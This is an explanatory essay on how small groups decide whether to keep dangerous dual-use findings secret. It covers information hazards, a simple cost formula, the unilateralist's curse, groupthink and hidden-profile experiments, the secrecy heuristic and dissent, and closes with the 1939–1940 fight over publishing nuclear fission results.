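# How small groups decide to keep dangerous findings secret, and where those decisions go wrong

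## What a decision to withhold involves

Withholding a dangerous finding means deciding that others may not see all of it. A few people usually make this decision in private. Physicists argued about withholding research on nuclear fission in 1939, and biologists did the same in 2001 over a virus that killed vaccinated mice. AI developers have argued about it since 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2. Individual scientists, government advisory boards and company staff have all made such decisions. The difficulty is much the same in each field. Knowledge that helps an attacker often also helps whoever is trying to stop the attacker, and it is hard to tell beforehand which effect will be larger.

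### Findings, hazards and forms of withholding

A dual-use finding is a result that can be used both to protect or benefit people and to cause serious harm. A standard example is a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added an immune-regulating gene to mousepox, a virus of mice. The altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the same gene might also enable smallpox to overcome its vaccine. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts how people reacted. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because it worried that another group would add such a gene to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Critics thought publishing the experiment could only endanger society. Some experts decided that the publication had helped the security field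 by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on smallpox drugs.

A dangerous finding poses an information hazard, which the philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Three of his subtypes bear on what to withhold. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard lies in the bare idea, since a capable physicist who learns that a fission bomb is possible can work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, since an attacker who faces countless ways of doing harm gains from learning which ones worry the experts. Cutting the details from a paper guards against a data hazard, but the paper still spreads the idea and draws attention to it.

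Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom remarks that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

Withholding covers any decision not to share a finding fully. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the choice into content, timing and distribution, and the usual forms of withholding vary one or more of these. The simplest form is silence. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). Another form is delay, which is routine in computer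 security. Someone who finds a software flaw warns the vendor and goes public later, often after about a month. A third form is redaction, which means publishing a finding without the details that others would need to reproduce it. In 2013 the discoverers of what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin published their papers without its gene sequence.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes two further forms of withholding that AI developers have used. In a staged release, developers publish the parts over time, as when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but kept back the trained weights (the numbers that make the model work) of its larger versions. Under restricted access, only approved people or organisations get the full finding or model. A University of Washington team did something close to this with Grover, a model built to write fake news.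 For several months, researchers had to email the team to get the weights of the larger versions.

### The two mistakes

A group can make the mistake of withholding a finding whose release would have done more good than harm (needless secrecy) or of releasing one whose release does more harm than good (harmful disclosure). Harmful disclosure is easier to notice. If somebody uses a published method in an attack, investigators may trace it to a paper with names and a date on it. Needless secrecy can mean that nobody develops a treatment or that no outsider catches an error, and the people who would have benefited seldom know that they missed anything.

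Visible harms attract more blame than hidden ones, and US government secrecy shows the incentives this creates. Overclassification means marking government information secret when the rules or the public interest do not call for it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says its causes include officials' fear of repercussions for failing to protect something sensitive and the lack of accountability for classifying improperly. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 complained that nobody is held accountable for the long-term costs of excessive classification, which it judged substantial. Edgar, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted that passage to a committee of Congress. The Brennan Center argues that excessive secrecy also makes threats harder to anticipate, because it stops agencies from sharing information with one another and with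 local police.

Other workplaces encourage publication. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for work that scientists choose not to publish. Many funders also require researchers to make their data public. Companies are a mixed case, because withholding a result from attackers also keeps it from competitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that AI laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and that a few wealthy groups could end up controlling the technology. What an employer rewards is probably the first thing to check when guessing which mistake a group is prone to make.

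### When withholding is worth its cost

A small formula shows what the decision turns on. It compares withholding a finding with publishing it in full today:

net value of withholding = (h − b) × T − S

Here h is the yearly harm that publication would enable, and b is the yearly benefit it would bring to defenders and checkers. T is the number of years until the secret ends through a leak, deliberate release or independent rediscovery (someone without access to the secret finding the same thing). S is the fixed burden of keeping the secret, from vetting, secure storage and lost trust.

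With the illustrative values h = 10, b = 6 and S = 5, in arbitrary units, withholding is worth (10 − 6) × 3 − 5 = +7 if the secret lasts three years. If it lasts one year, the value is (10 − 6) × 1 − 5 = −1, and the group should have published, even though the finding is just as dangerous. The break-even point is 5 ÷ 4 years, or 15 months. If an alarmed group put the harm, h, at 10 when it was really 7, its three-year secret is worth (7 − 6) × 3 − 5 = −2. If b is at least as large as h, no secret is worth keeping, however long it lasts.

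Shevlane and Dafoe work through most of the reasoning behind this formula, though they do not use the formula itself. Publication adds to harm only if it gives attackers something they can use and would not otherwise have had. An attacker with world-class skills may make the discovery alone, and an unskilled one cannot apply it, so the danger comes mostly from people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

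The benefit to defenders varies even more from field to field. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, which makes b large. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, lock by lock, so b was smaller. For uranium enrichment in the 1960s, b would have been close to zero, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

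People who could spot errors in the work also belong in b, because an error may survive if secrecy keeps them from seeing it. If the error concerns the danger itself, the group has been using the wrong h from the start.

T is probably the hardest quantity to guess, although researchers in some fields have measured rediscovery rates. Scientists who want to publish often argue that T is short and silence pointless because a rival will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That seems right for rival laboratories, since if every laboratory publishes because the others are about to, they are partly responsible for T being short. Shevlane and Dafoe do count the separate chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves.

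The formula leaves out the fact that a group can still publish a withheld finding next year but cannot recall a sequence once it is published. When h is very uncertain, this favours a short delay, provided that the group does reconsider. Lewis and colleagues likewise treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable. However, the people best placed to supply it may be outsiders whom the secrecy excludes.

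### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

The formula assumes a single decision-maker. Usually several people or groups hold the finding, and the outcome depends on how their judgements combine. Bostrom and colleagues call one way this goes wrong the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several actors can release a finding, the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides, so findings are released too often.

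This can happen even when the actors are unselfish and unbiased. In the model, N actors all want the common good, and each estimates the value of release with some random error. If release would in fact be harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, the chance is about a half with only four actors. Bostrom and colleagues' historical example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that was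 a mistake.

Suppose five actors each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a finding. If the finding is harmful and any one of them can release it, it stays secret only if all five judge correctly. The probability of that is 0.8^5, or 33%, so harmful disclosure follows 67% of the time. If the finding should be released but any one of them can block it, needless secrecy also follows 67% of the time, because one actor who wrongly thinks it dangerous is enough to stop it. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and treat it as the same problem in reverse, with the veto in the United Nations Security Council as one of their examples. A majority vote errs much less often than either rule.

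| Rule among five members | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a beneficial finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 67% | 0.03% |
| Any one may block | 0.03% | 67% |
| Majority decides | 6% | 6% |

These figures assume that members err independently, but colleagues who read the same briefing and trained in the same departments do not. If their judgements were identical, five people would be no better than one, and every figure in the table would be 20%. A more realistic case lies in between, for example if the five share one judgement half the time and judge separately the other half. If any one member can release the finding, the group then goes wrong 44% of the time instead of 67%. But the majority's error rate rises from 6% to 13%, and the chance that all five are wrong together rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10, so a unanimous vote among like-minded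 people is much weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the argument, acknowledges that real actors are likely to have non-independent information and adds that majority voting can tolerate some correlation.

The curse also assumes that people act directly on their own impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, considers someone who reasons more carefully. My decision matters only if nobody else releases the finding. If nobody else has, the others probably think it harmful, so I should doubt my own view. But if everyone reasons this way, I can learn nothing from their silence and have only my own view to go on. The post's solution is for each person who favours release to go ahead only with some probability, which is about 15% in a group of fifteen whose impressions are right 75%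 of the time. The group still makes many mistakes, and the post recommends a majority vote instead.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a similar correction, in which the bar for acting alone rises with the number of actors, but they doubt that people can calculate it. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that people with a veto should make the opposite correction and raise their estimate of the benefit.

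Real people seem to fall between the naive model and the careful one. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants generally acted alone too often, as the curse predicts, but they were also reluctant to bear sole responsibility for an unexpectedly bad outcome. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A handful of experts deciding about a dangerous finding are close to that situation, so such groups may not lean towards release.

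Another objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues propose a general remedy, a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act or block alone should do so less often. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have stayed silent under this principle, since most colleagues with the same clearance would have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse was a useful counterweight.

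Armstrong's answer is more useful for dual-use findings. Many institutions already catch optimists' errors. For example, a chemist can safely forward a doubtful drug candidate because later tests are designed to find its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where no later stage catches such errors. A published recipe for a pathogen fits that description better than a leaked history of a war.

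Better individual judgement helps under either rule. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigners for the welfare of AI systems, describes ten hypothetical organisations that each misjudge a harmful plan 10% of the time. The chance that none of them goes ahead is 35%. If outside criticism and internal review cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, that chance rises to 74%.

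### Why few people decide, and which cases come to light

Small groups make these decisions partly for speed, even though these odds might seem to favor wide consultation. The choice has to come early because, as Lewis and colleagues warn, a public dispute about suppressing a result that has already reached a conference or journal advertises it. Expertise also matters, because only a few specialists may be able to tell what a result would let an attacker do. Each extra person who knows is another possible leak, so a larger group means a smaller T in the formula. If every holder of a secret had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year (again an illustrative figure), ten people would have an 82% chance of keeping it through the year, and a hundred people only 13%.

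Consulting outsiders about a secret finding is also difficult because they cannot judge it without knowing what it is, and telling them may amount to the very release in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. The experts would then be guessing at outsiders' views, and their group may already suffer from groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for a cohesive group's tendency to move towards agreement at the expense of testing its assumptions. The group may also overlook unshared information, the facts that only one or a few members know.

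Nobody can work out from the known cases how often such groups decide well, because a secret that is kept leaves no case to study. After the mousepox paper, according to Lewis and colleagues, stories circulated about researchers who had thrown out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly hazardous result and published nothing. If the stories are true, outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions were wise or wasteful. Rotblat's silence is known only because he broke it, confiding in colleagues once war had begun and so setting off the British bomb project. The known cases are mostly secrets that leaked, findings that someone else rediscovered, and disputes that insiders made public, so they make secrets look harder to keep than they are. They also leave out an unknown amount of needless secrecy, because groups that successfully hid harmless findings do not appear among them.

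## What experiments show about closed groups

The known cases cannot show how often groups decide badly, but psychologists can measure this by giving groups a problem with a predetermined best answer and counting how often they find it. The best-known explanation for group failure is groupthink, in which pressure to agree leads to bad decisions. A less famous explanation, with much stronger experimental support, is that group discussions leave out facts that only one member knows.

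### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba under a CIA plan. Cuban forces killed or captured many of them, and the United States later ransomed the prisoners with money and medical supplies. President Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the invasion for three months before approving it. Kennedy asked afterwards, "How could we have been so stupid?", according to HSTalks, an educational publisher.

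Irving Janis attributed the Bay of Pigs failure to how the advisers behaved as a group. He compared it and three other American failures (the neglected defence of Pearl Harbor and the escalations of the Korean and Vietnam wars) with two decisions he admired, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes the resulting theory and the research on it. The theory holds that groupthink arises when a cohesive group is insulated from outsiders, has a leader who promotes one option and lacks a methodical way of deciding. Janis later added three more causes: a shared ideology, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem.

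Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They also keep doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and believe that everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the group as a result considers few alternatives, makes little use of experts and draws up no contingency plans.

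A small group deciding in private about a dangerous finding meets at least one of Janis's conditions for groupthink by design, because secrecy insulates it from outsiders. Its members have often had the same training as well. If Janis was right, such groups should be prone to groupthink.

### How the theory has fared

Janis inferred his theory largely from the cases he used to illustrate it, so those cases cannot also test it. Scholars have since gained access to declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and much of this material does not support his account of either decision. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers a different explanation for the Bay of Pigs and Watergate, which it calls a "runaway norm".

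Other researchers have tested parts of the theory on historical cases. In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues used books and articles about ten government decisions to score the group dynamics behind each. According to Esser, they agreed with Janis on which of his original cases were groupthink. Faults in structure and procedure predicted groupthink, but cohesion and a stressful situation did not. Herek, Janis and Huth had earlier scored 19 international crises and found that decisions with more procedural defects turned out worse for American interests. This supports the theory's last step, that a bad process leads to bad outcomes, but it does not show that pressure to agree caused the bad process.

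McCauley reread the same cases in 1989 and concluded that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had gone along in public while privately disagreeing. In the other groupthink cases, the members had come to believe in the plan. A secret ballot would bring out private doubts, but it would not help once everybody had sincerely changed their mind.

The laboratory evidence is thin. Esser found eleven experiments on groupthink, nearly all with different tasks. To create cohesive groups, experimenters put friends together, told members that their personalities matched, or offered a prize to the best group. These methods mostly failed to produce groupthink, and in three of the experiments the cohesive groups censored themselves less than the others. A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions.

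Janis's claim about leaders has held up better. Groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions. When such leaders announced their preferred solution early, groups tended to adopt it, although members privately agreed with it less. His claim about procedures also has some support. In one experiment, groups that had to reach unanimity made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

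Insulation is the cause of groupthink that matters most for secret decisions, but only one of the laboratory studies examined it. In that study, the insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted. Contrary to his theory, they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. In McCauley's historical analysis, insulation was one of the better predictors of groupthink, but the analysis covered only eight decisions.

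Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, concluded that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the groupthink model's 24 variables, with mixed results. Calling a bad decision groupthink therefore explains little. The theory's more modest but useful lesson is that a chair who wants to hear objections should probably speak last, and that it matters little whether the members like each other.

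### Facts that only one member knows

The other line of research began with *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), in which students at an American university read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones in his full profile, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining points were neutral.

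In some groups every member read everything, which made the task easy. In other groups each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and each member had a different two. Each also read all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Each member therefore had reason to prefer B, although the group as a whole had enough information to see that A was better. If all four members had mentioned the two good points they knew about A, everyone would have heard all eight. The experimenters warned participants that their colleagues might know things they did not.

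Other groups read profiles that made two members lean towards B and two towards C. Stasser and Titus expected the disagreement to produce a more thorough discussion.

| What members had read | Members preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Partial profiles, all tilted towards B | 25% | 24% |
| Partial profiles, half tilted towards B and half towards C | 21% | 12% |

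Where the profiles favoured B, discussion strengthened the mistake, raising the share of members who preferred him from 61% to 75%. Disagreement between supporters of B and C did not help either. Seven groups with partial profiles chose A, but each happened to include at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons. A fact that four people have read has four chances of coming up, while a fact that only one person has read comes up only if that person remembers and mentions it. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer, so B's supporters talked about B's good points. The participants' memories fit this explanation. After the discussion, those with partial profiles recalled more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but no more of his bad ones.

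Researchers call this a hidden profile, and many have repeated the experiment with other tasks. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* that the share of unique facts a group mentioned correlated with the quality of its decision at r = 0.56, a large effect. The share of the discussion spent on such facts correlated less strongly (r = 0.25). Statistically, the first measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality and the second for about 6%. Mentioning a fact once therefore seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

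*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* reports that the same meta-analysis found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them. Adding members may not solve this, because larger groups talk for longer but spend more of that time on facts everyone knows, and they don't necessarily bring out more of the facts that only some members have.

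However, it may help if group members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a crime. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had unique clues. This is some evidence against the idea that cohesion is what makes small groups fail.

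Most participants in this research were students doing short tasks with no real danger. Stasser and Titus recruited theirs from introductory psychology courses, and choosing the wrong president would harm nobody. An expert who knows that a mistake could cost lives may work harder to recall an awkward fact, or may be more afraid to mention it. Experimenters also design hidden profiles so that first impressions mislead. A real committee's first impression will often be right, so its error rate could be far below 82%, the share of groups with partial profiles that failed to choose A.

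Field evidence is scarce because closed groups rarely let researchers listen to their discussions. For example, the American biosecurity board's votes on two bird flu papers show what its members concluded but not which facts they failed to mention. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) say in *Secrets at work* that even the effects of keeping an organisation's secrets are largely unknown.

### Three reviewers and one finding

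This could produce needless secrecy. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a laboratory may publish a method for growing a virus. All three have read the same security briefing, which gives two reasons against publication. Each also knows one reason in favour that the others do not. The first knows that a vaccine team needs the method, the second that a rival laboratory has already described most of it, and the third that the attack in the briefing would fail for technical reasons. All five reasons carry equal weight. Each reviewer sees two reasons against and one in favour, so all three would withhold the method. If they shared what they knew, they would have three reasons in favour and two against, and should allow publication.

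Now suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. All three know the reasons against release, so the chance that at least one of them mentions a given reason is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. Each reason in favour has only a 50% chance of coming up because only one reviewer knows it. A reviewer must hear both colleagues' private facts to see that publication is better, since hearing only one leaves two reasons on each side. If reviewers who see a tie keep their first view, a majority for release requires all three to share their private facts. The chance of that is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If reviewers are more reluctant to raise facts that go against their own leaning, and do so only 30% of the time, the chance of a majority for release falls to 2.7%.

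One remedy is to have everyone report what they know before anyone says what they prefer. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt tried this. Of the groups that exchanged facts first, 40% found the best option, compared with 7% of groups that began with their preferences. Most of the groups that exchanged facts first still failed, partly because people judge new facts by whether they fit the view they already hold. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of all groups would fail even if members shared every fact.

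The same arithmetic can also lead a group to publish something harmful. If all three reviewers know two benefits of publishing and each knows a different route to misuse, they will probably release something they should have withheld. Which mistake a group makes depends on what all its members already know. The members of a panel that meets because of a security concern have probably all read about the danger, so they seem more likely to err by keeping something secret needlessly. In a laboratory that is about to publish, everyone knows why the work is exciting, and perhaps only one person has thought about how it could be misused.

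The example favors closed groups because the three reviewers hold every fact they need between them, as did the students in Stasser and Titus's groups. If the person who knows that the attack would fail is not on the panel, the panel will not learn that fact, however it runs the meeting.

### Whether a secret label makes evidence look better

Members may also overrate their evidence because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

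In another experiment, the researchers used two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, which disagreed about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. They randomly chose which paper to describe as formerly classified. Most participants thought whichever paper had that label was more accurate and better reasoned, according to the researchers' account quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013).

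In the remaining experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the National Security Council had acted more wisely in relying on it.

Because assignment was random, the label itself caused the difference. Trusting the label may still be reasonable, since governments might classify their better information. But if a secret warning about a dangerous finding is no better than a public one, a group that trusts it more because of the label will overestimate the harm of publication. The third experiment also suggests that outsiders may approve of a decision more readily when they hear that it rested on secret evidence. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two nationally representative survey experiments that when unnamed officials reveal part of a secret, people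 may infer that a policy is succeeding and become more willing to support military force.

Insiders' accounts suggest that even people who handle secrets every day are impressed by them. National Intelligence University (2023) describes a strong preference for classified over public sources in the American intelligence agencies, which sometimes makes their work less accurate. In Lawfare, a national security publication, a career analyst of public sources similarly complains that the agencies value information only once it is classified, and argues that this habit leads them to overclassify. These accounts are experienced observers' impressions. Audits of official secrecy can't confirm them, because counting wrongly classified documents doesn't show whether the label changed anyone's mind.

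### Real dissent, appointed dissent and accountability

A common remedy for premature agreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared this with having a member who truly disagreed. Participants who faced a devil's advocate either knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, knew that the advocate did not believe it, or did not know either way. People produced more and better solutions with the real dissenter than in any of these three conditions. In an earlier experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, which may explain the difference.

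An experiment with 201 employees and managers, rather than students, also supports this result. Groups of three whose members really disagreed were less likely to look only for information that backed their favourite, and the disagreement helped more than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups choosing a job candidate and also concluded that dissent improves decisions. But Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit when they split their groups between B and C, so disagreement does not guarantee a better decision.

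Appointed dissent still has some value. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues review, devil's advocacy improved decisions but caused more personal friction. In another, each of three members had to champion a different candidate. The groups discussed more unshared facts but chose no better. Nicholson and colleagues also tested their own method, in which a group imagines that its decision has failed badly and works out why. In a hiring task, this improved both the exchange of information and the decision.

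The best approach for a group with a secret is probably to recruit someone who already disagrees. That may be difficult if the people who control access admit only colleagues whose judgement they share. It is easier to appoint a member to argue the opposing case, or to have the group imagine that its decision has failed, because neither requires telling anyone new.

Making members answer for their decision has had mixed results. Kroon and colleagues told some groups that they would be held accountable, either individually or together. Esser reports that these groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A second study found similar effects among men but not women. In 1998, Stewart, Billings and Stasser studied groups in which some members knew facts that others did not. Making these groups more accountable to an outside audience improved neither the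 exchange of information nor the decision.

Members probably have more reason to look for weaknesses on every side when they do not know what their reviewer wants to hear, because they cannot prepare a case to please that person.

Accountability may also change which mistake a group makes. Kroon's accountable groups avoided risky choices, and withholding a dangerous finding usually feels like the least risky choice because needless secrecy is harder to notice than a harmful disclosure. A reviewer who asks only whether the group prevented harm could therefore get more careful discussion but also more needless secrecy. Asking the group to account for what is lost by withholding a finding as well would give it a reason to look for both mistakes.

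## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

When physicists first argued about keeping nuclear fission secret, in early 1939, they answered to no government or outside reviewer. Chemists in Berlin had found in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, which releases energy. If each split also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might be used in a power station or a bomb. Only two groups, one at Columbia University in New York and one in Paris, were running the difficult experiment that could show whether these neutrons were released.

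### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist with no permanent job, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science.

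When news of fission reached New York, Szilard asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to urge secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi and Szilard disagreed less about the physics than about how to treat a small chance of catastrophe. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and prepare.

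On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", and promised to cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy, so the French learned that they had a competitor and had no sign that he would withhold his results. Weeks passed without a cable, and they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

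Meanwhile, Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons. Fermi's team found them too, by a different method. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, tried to persuade Fermi to keep the papers secret. Fermi said that this was a democracy and that he would accept the majority's wish, and agreed to ask the journal to delay publication.

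But this two-to-one majority did not bind Joliot's group in Paris, which had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, they would know Joliot's results while Joliot would not know theirs, and Joliot would have to agree to secrecy too. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

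While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends negotiated most of an international agreement. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf telegraphed the terms to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group that had been doing related work promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but agreed to go along, which left the French as the main group yet to agree.

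### Why Paris refused

Joliot's group cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already told the press about the Washington group's neutrons. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless side effect and that the Washington group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot's final reply was "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

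Weart, who used Joliot's papers and the recollections of his colleagues, gives several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they expected to have trouble raising money to develop it if others published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Finally, they expected copies passed around four countries to reach Germany anyway. In a letter to Szilard on 19 April, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but wrote that it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question.

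Shevlane and Dafoe would leave worries about rivals out of decisions about secrecy, and Joliot's worry was also largely mistaken, since the rivals he knew of had agreed to wait. His doubts about a bomb were better founded. Physicists at the time imagined a weapon containing tons of natural uranium, and Weart judges that the French were entirely right to think such a bomb unlikely for many years.

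Pegram then gave up as well, partly because he lacked facts that Szilard had. He did not know how many laboratories had joined the scheme. Rabi had also discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was already out. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and pledged him to secrecy. This unshared information helped move the group towards publication.

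On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French paper made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. Columbia's estimate of about two would have made one look barely possible. In Germany, three physicists wrote to government ministries about the prospects. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and that Szilard's effort had "failed disastrously".

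That verdict is probably too simple. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of public reaction to the discovery, found that the prospect of a hugely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939, so the French paper added a number to an idea the public already had. The paper helped start the British programme as well as the German one. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account published in August 1945, describes how British optimism about a bomb helped persuade American officials to expand their work in 1941. Even if publishing the paper did harm, it also helped the side that Szilard wanted to win.

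### The Breit committee

After war began in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy. The only response came at a meeting in April 1940, when an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper arguing that a uranium-graphite reactor would probably work. He used it as leverage, telling Albert Einstein that he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Einstein then warned in a letter, which an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt, that the paper would appear in print unless somebody delayed it. Szilard also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He recognised that this was a sacrifice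 for someone who had not yet made a name, and he suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications.

In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a uranium reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that there was an official scheme. There wasn't one yet, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

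Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences. That spring, he proposed at a meeting of its research council that a committee control publication. The council set up a "Reference Committee" under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart to cover every field of possible military interest, with subcommittees for particular subjects. Breit chaired the one on uranium. According to Smyth, its other members were Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, George Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner.

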